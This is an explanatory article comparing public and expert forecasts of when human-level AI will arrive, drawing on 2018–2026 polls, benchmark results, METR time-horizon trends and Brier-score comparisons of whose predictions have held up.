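In YouGov's July 2026 poll, Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity.

Younger people also rate AI more highly than older people do, and one possible explanation is that they use it more. CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and its pollsters similarly suggested that this might be because younger people are more familiar with AI.

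A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives little support to that idea. The center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and broke down the answers by age and by how often people had used AI in the past month. "Heavy" users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Group | Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expect a positive impact on the US within ten years | Expect a negative impact on the US | Expect a negative impact on jobs |
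|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 53% | 9% | 54% | 58% |
| Light users | 76% | 14% | 40% | 59% |
| Heavy users | 91% | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Aged 18–29 | 89% | 11% | 47% | 69% |
| Aged 30–49 | 79% | 21% | 42% | 57% |
| Aged 50–64 | 70% | 14% | 40% | 60% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 21% | 30% | 50% |

Heavy users and non-users were almost equally pessimistic about jobs, so familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on "employment and jobs" rather than the number of jobs, which may partly explain why its result conflicts with CBS's.

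The table also shows that heavy users had a much better opinion of AI's overall impact than non-users, but adults under 30 had a worse opinion than pensioners, even though the younger group used AI more. Age therefore can't explain why users are more positive, and if anything it hides part of the gap between users and non-users. Gallup (2026) similarly notes that adults in Generation Z have become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

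Other polls show the same gap between users and non-users. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of Americans who had seen someone use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all Americans.

What people use AI for probably also affects their expectations. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of Americans had used it to look up the answer to a question, 25% for recipes or cooking advice, and 11% for help with coding. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe learns that it is fluent and quick, but very little about whether it could manage a three-month engineering project, the kind of ability that separates a clever assistant from AGI.

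Many people already think chatbots would outperform them at fairly difficult tasks. In the same poll, 35% of Americans thought they would do worse than a chatbot at picking stocks, while 16% thought they would do better. They were more evenly divided on predicting the winners of national elections, with 25% expecting to do worse and 21% better. Large numbers weren't sure in either case. These answers are about today's AI, though, and people can be impressed by it without expecting AGI by any particular date.

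### Do people who know more give later dates?

In GovAI's 2018 survey, Americans with a computing or engineering degree thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less likely than other respondents did. If familiarity made people expect AGI sooner, this group should have given some of the earliest dates.

The difference was small, though, and GovAI notes that the graduates' forecasts overlapped considerably with the general public's. None of these graduates had used a modern chatbot, either.

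In Sweden, Fors Connolly and colleagues found that the "optimists" tended to have more education and to rate their own knowledge of AI more highly. They were also much less likely than the "ambivalent" group to expect uncontrollable superintelligence. Knowledge may make people sceptical about very powerful AI, but the question was only about superintelligence that humans couldn't control, and an optimist might expect superintelligence and trust humans to control it. Among the Swedes who expected each development, education had no significant relationship with the dates they gave.

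Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of what people know. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed without knowing how researchers train one.

The link between knowing more about AI and forecasting later dates may not have lasted after ChatGPT's release. LEAP's experts now expect faster progress than its public respondents do on most questions. In 2018, people who knew about AI mostly knew how much machines still couldn't do, but by 2026 they also knew how quickly machines were overcoming those limits, which could lead them to forecast earlier dates.

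### Which came first?

Heavy users rate AI more highly, for at least three possible reasons. Using AI may raise their opinion of it. People who already think AI is clever may be more likely to use it. Or something else, such as age or education, may lead people both to use AI and to think well of it.

The figures for age allow a rough check of how large a gap it could produce by itself. In the Annenberg survey, about 43% of adults under 50 were heavy users, compared with 25% of those aged 50 or over. Suppose that using AI has no effect on anyone's opinion. Suppose also that 48% of the younger half of the population and 31% of the older half think AI is at least as good at thinking as humans, as in YouGov's May–June poll. (YouGov drew the line at 45 and not 50, but that hardly matters here.)

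In a group of 100 younger and 100 older people, 68 would be heavy chatbot users, 43 of them younger. About 28 of the 68, or 42%, would think AI at least matched humans, compared with 38% of the other 132. Age alone would therefore produce a gap of about four points between heavy users and everyone else, even if chatbot use had no effect on people's views. That would not explain a much larger gap.

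Education and work could also contribute. In YouGov's April poll, 64% of employed graduates said a lot of their work involved computers, compared with 38% of employees without a degree. An office worker whose employer provides a chatbot may use it daily and also do work that AI is unusually good at.

Randomly assigning who uses AI is the most reliable way to test whether use changes people's minds. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in an online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Participants who used generative AI became more positive about it but didn't feel more at risk from it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policies, whereas the timeline texts in Menon and Zhang's experiment had no effect on policy views.

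The British study shows that using AI can improve people's attitudes towards it, so the gap between users and non-users may not be entirely due to who chooses to use AI. It doesn't show that use makes people expect AGI sooner, because nobody asked participants to forecast a date. If anything, the result on risk suggests the opposite, since people who had come to believe that AI would soon do their job should have felt less secure. But they might have expected AI to take over parts of the job and leave them employed.

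A survey that returns to the same people could also help. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice in 2026, about four months apart, and enough of them changed their habits to make a comparison possible. The share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%. Annenberg didn't ask when they expected AGI, but adding that question to future rounds would help to separate the explanations:

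- If use changes beliefs, people who start using AI between two rounds should change their dates more than similar people who don't.
- If believers are more inclined to use AI, non-users who give early dates in one round should be more likely to have become users by the next.
- If age or education is responsible, the gap should mostly disappear when analysts compare users and non-users of the same age with the same schooling.

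More than one of these could be true. Even the first result wouldn't be conclusive, because something else, such as a new job, could lead a person both to start using AI and to expect more of it.

National trends suggest that using chatbots has at most a modest effect on when people expect human-level AI. In Public First's American polls, the share who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 20% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, and awareness of it nearly doubled, but the share who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s hardly changed. If every new user had become 40 percentage points more likely to expect it by then, that share would have risen by six points, which the polls should have detected. An effect half that size would have raised it by only three points, which could have fallen within the margin of error.

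Use has spread much further since then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, YouGov found a slight fall in the share who said AI had overtaken people or was likely to. Using AI may still have raised some people's expectations, but others must then have lowered theirs.

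## Whose forecasts have held up better so far?

Researchers' forecasts have held up better so far on the strict definitions, because AI still can't do every task or every job. Experts and the public both underestimated progress on milestones that AI has already reached, such as high scores on very hard maths problems, and the public underestimated it more. GovAI's forecast from 2018 could best show which group was more accurate, but nobody can score it properly until 2028.

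### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is most impressive in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In early December, GeekRadar reported that another OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with the main result again proved in Lean.

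AI is much less reliable at ordinary paid work, but it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test using its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading models averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best average to 82% in November, but Hong found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at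 real work?*, 2026).

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

Work that requires judgement is harder to grade, and AI is worse at it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

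### Which thresholds has AI reached?

| Threshold | Who forecast it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving maths problems that the best mathematicians cannot | US adults, 2026 (YouGov) | Met |
| "AGI", undefined | US adults, 2023 (Sentience Institute) | Arguable |
| Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | US adults, 2018 (GovAI) | Arguable for computer work, unmet overall |
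| Most professions, as well as a typical human | News readers and experts, 2017 (Walsh) | Unmet |
| Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | LEAP panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Unmet |
| All types of jobs, as well as humans | Swedish adults, 2024 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | Unmet |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2016–2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Unmet |

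The third row is the hardest to judge. GovAI compared machines with the median human, who couldn't complete most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index either. A model can therefore fall short of professionals more than half the time and still do the same work far better than the median person. If the definition covered only work done on a computer, someone could reasonably say AI had met it. But "almost all" economically relevant tasks must include a good share of the lifting, cooking, repairing and nursing that people do for a living, and no robot on sale comes close to doing all that.

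Epoch's results show that AI hasn't met LEAP's definition, because no model matched Epoch's researchers and designers, who work in mainly non-physical occupations.

What "AGI" means depends on who is using the word. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Mollick excluded the physical world, dealing with other people and most jobs. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that one of OpenAI's leaders had said AGI was here, though a company launching a product isn't a neutral judge.

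### The dates that have come due

The earliest forecast was the AIMS respondents' median of 2025 for AGI. The question didn't define AGI, so nobody can score the answers. The forecast was at least a year too early if respondents meant something like Mollick's definition, but it was right if they meant a chatbot that could discuss almost any subject. In that case, some of them could have answered in 2023 that AGI already existed. Their median for human-level AI and superintelligence was 2028, so those forecasts are still open.

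GovAI's analysts derived a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2026 from the American public's answers. HLMI hasn't arrived, at least if physical tasks count, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Its Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome) is 0.25 whether or not HLMI arrives, which is the same score a forecaster with no knowledge would get by answering "50%" to every question.

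The news readers Walsh surveyed gave a 10% chance of a machine that could do most professions by 2026, while the AI experts he surveyed didn't expect the chance to reach 10% until 2035. Both groups were right to think it unlikely by now. The experts did slightly better, since they must have put the chance for 2026 below 10%.

The researchers who forecast in 2016 that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2061 have been right so far. But to be right as of 2026, they only had to think that it probably wouldn't arrive within a decade, and a forecast of 2200 would have held up just as well.

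### What 2028 will decide

The American public's forecast of a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028 is a better test than the derived date of 2026, because GovAI asked about 2028 directly.

In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, so their figure for 2028 must have been a little higher. The table uses 10% for simplicity. It also includes the 5% chance by 2030 that machine-learning researchers gave in 2019, because their definition was much closer to the public's.

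| Forecast | Brier score if HLMI arrives in time | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2018: 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| AI researchers, 2016: about 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019: 5% | 0.90 | Less than 0.01 |

Lower scores are better. The public's score depends little on the outcome, because its 54% forecast is so close to an even chance. The researchers' forecast was further from even, so the outcome affects their score much more.

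On average, the forecast closer to the true probability scores better. The midpoint between the researchers' 10% and the public's 54% is 32%, so anyone who now thinks HLMI has more than a 32% chance of arriving by 2028 should expect the public to score better. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which favours the public, though its forecast covers only white-collar work. LEAP's experts, whose answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, should expect the researchers to score much better.

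Both groups could also do well, because the 2016 researchers were forecasting a milestone that is harder for machines to reach. If by 2028 machines beat the median human at almost all tasks but still can't do every task more cheaply than workers, the public would score 0.21 and the 2016 researchers 0.01, each on their own question.

The 2019 researchers' definition was nearly identical to the public's, which makes comparing the two groups fairer, and the comparison can extend beyond 2028. Both groups also gave probabilities for around 2040 (70% for the public, 18% for the researchers) and around 2070 (88% and 63%). The next table shows the average of each group's three Brier scores, ignoring that the researchers' dates were two years later than the public's.

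| If HLMI arrives in | American public, 2018 | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 2035 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 2050 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| After 2070, or never | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The public could therefore be wrong about 2028 and still be closer than the experts overall, provided HLMI arrived by the late 2030s. This assumes that people can agree on whether it has arrived. Nobody is assigned to judge whether GovAI's definition has been met, and a dispute about "almost all" could easily last for years.

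### Forecasts of the time horizon

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the task length at which an AI's estimated chance of success falls to 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it, and then fits a curve for each AI showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

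When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for December ranged from 3 hours among the public to 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, nearly reached those of the experts and superforecasters with more than seven months to go.

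METR updated its measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, so this figure can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts. It may well be for a 50% success rate, which always gives a longer task length than an 80% rate.

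METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons, which allows a rough estimate. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 3.1 hours in early May, it would have been about 11 hours by 20 November. That would be three times what the experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. AI would also have already passed the eight-hour mark, which even the superforecasters didn't expect until 2028.

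The eight-hour claim is less secure than the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The eleven-hour horizon could therefore be about five hours, which is above all three year-end forecasts but less than a working day. METR had also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those LEAP's panel saw.

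Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This gave forecasters in spring 2026 a sensible reason to expect progress to slow as tasks got longer, though it doesn't seem to have slowed.

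### Experts underestimated progress too

The clearest case is FrontierMath. LEAP's experts forecast a score of 75%, and its public forecast 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% about four years before the date those forecasts were for. OpenAI's score is for the hardest tier, which may not be exactly the set of problems LEAP's forecasts covered, but a model that can solve nearly all of those should solve more than 75% of the easier ones.

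People who study AI timelines professionally made the same kind of mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast made on 14 January about METR's 50% time horizon, when the longest was about five hours. Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th percentile). Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. That measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But if November's figure of a working week is a 50% time horizon, it is at the top of Cotra's range.

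In Todd's review, superforecasters predicted recent AI progress less accurately than AI experts did. But in LEAP's spring survey, superforecasters gave the highest year-end figure and the earliest date for eight-hour tasks. They may have learned from their earlier errors.

The AGI forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were cautious. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report their answers to one question, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median chance that he would do so by 2030 was 1% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The five specialists in AI gave 9%. If he does so by then, the three forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.83, where 1 is the worst possible score.

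However, fast progress on benchmarks doesn't show that long dates for AGI are wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an 80% time horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores with estimates from real work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

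Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to turn METR's trend directly into a date for AGI. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well.

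### Was the public just lucky?

Even if HLMI arrives by 2028, a sceptic could say that the public deserves no credit, because people who always say "soon" will eventually be right. One of the tournament teams Hadshar describes made the related point that many optimistic predictions had failed in the about 75 years that AI had existed as an idea.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can show how much this matters. Suppose a pollster had asked every decade from 1958 whether HLMI would arrive within ten years, and it arrived in the seventh decade. A public that said 54% every time would average 0.28, while researchers who said 10% every time would average 0.12. The researchers would score better even though they gave HLMI only a 10% chance in the decade it arrived. The public would score better only if HLMI had arrived by the third decade.

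But nobody knows whether the public would have said "soon" in 1958 or 1988, because nobody seems to have asked. The expected wait got shorter between the two American polls from before and after ChatGPT. A sceptic who thinks the date keeps receding would expect the opposite, though the two surveys differed too much for this to prove anything. More recent answers are harder to reconcile with the claim that the public always says "soon". In spring 2026, only 14% of Americans expected AI to be better than professionals at running a business within ten years.

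A defender of the public can also reply that the experts' long dates had no better basis than the public's. Sarma and colleagues point out that the researchers' date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The tournament forecasters were inconsistent as well. The experts' median chance of AGI by 2050 was 45.5%, but when the organisers surveyed them afterwards, their median chance by 2070 was 25%. The superforecasters went from about 21% by 2050 to 13% by 2070. The second question set a harder threshold, AI that could cheaply replace human labour altogether, and many more people answered it, which may partly explain the drop. Still, the drop suggests that small changes in the question affected their forecasts more than twenty extra years of progress.

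The experts' forecasts were also not independent of each other. The teams in Hadshar's account cited Metaculus, Cotra's model and the AI Impacts survey as reasons for their own dates, and one suggested deferring to people who had studied the subject for longer. Similar dates from several groups are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

Experts seem to have revised their forecasts more readily than the public, both after ChatGPT's release and between LEAP's two surveys of AI's importance. Good forecasters should revise when they have been too cautious, but a date that can move by 48 years in one revision can't have had much evidence behind it.
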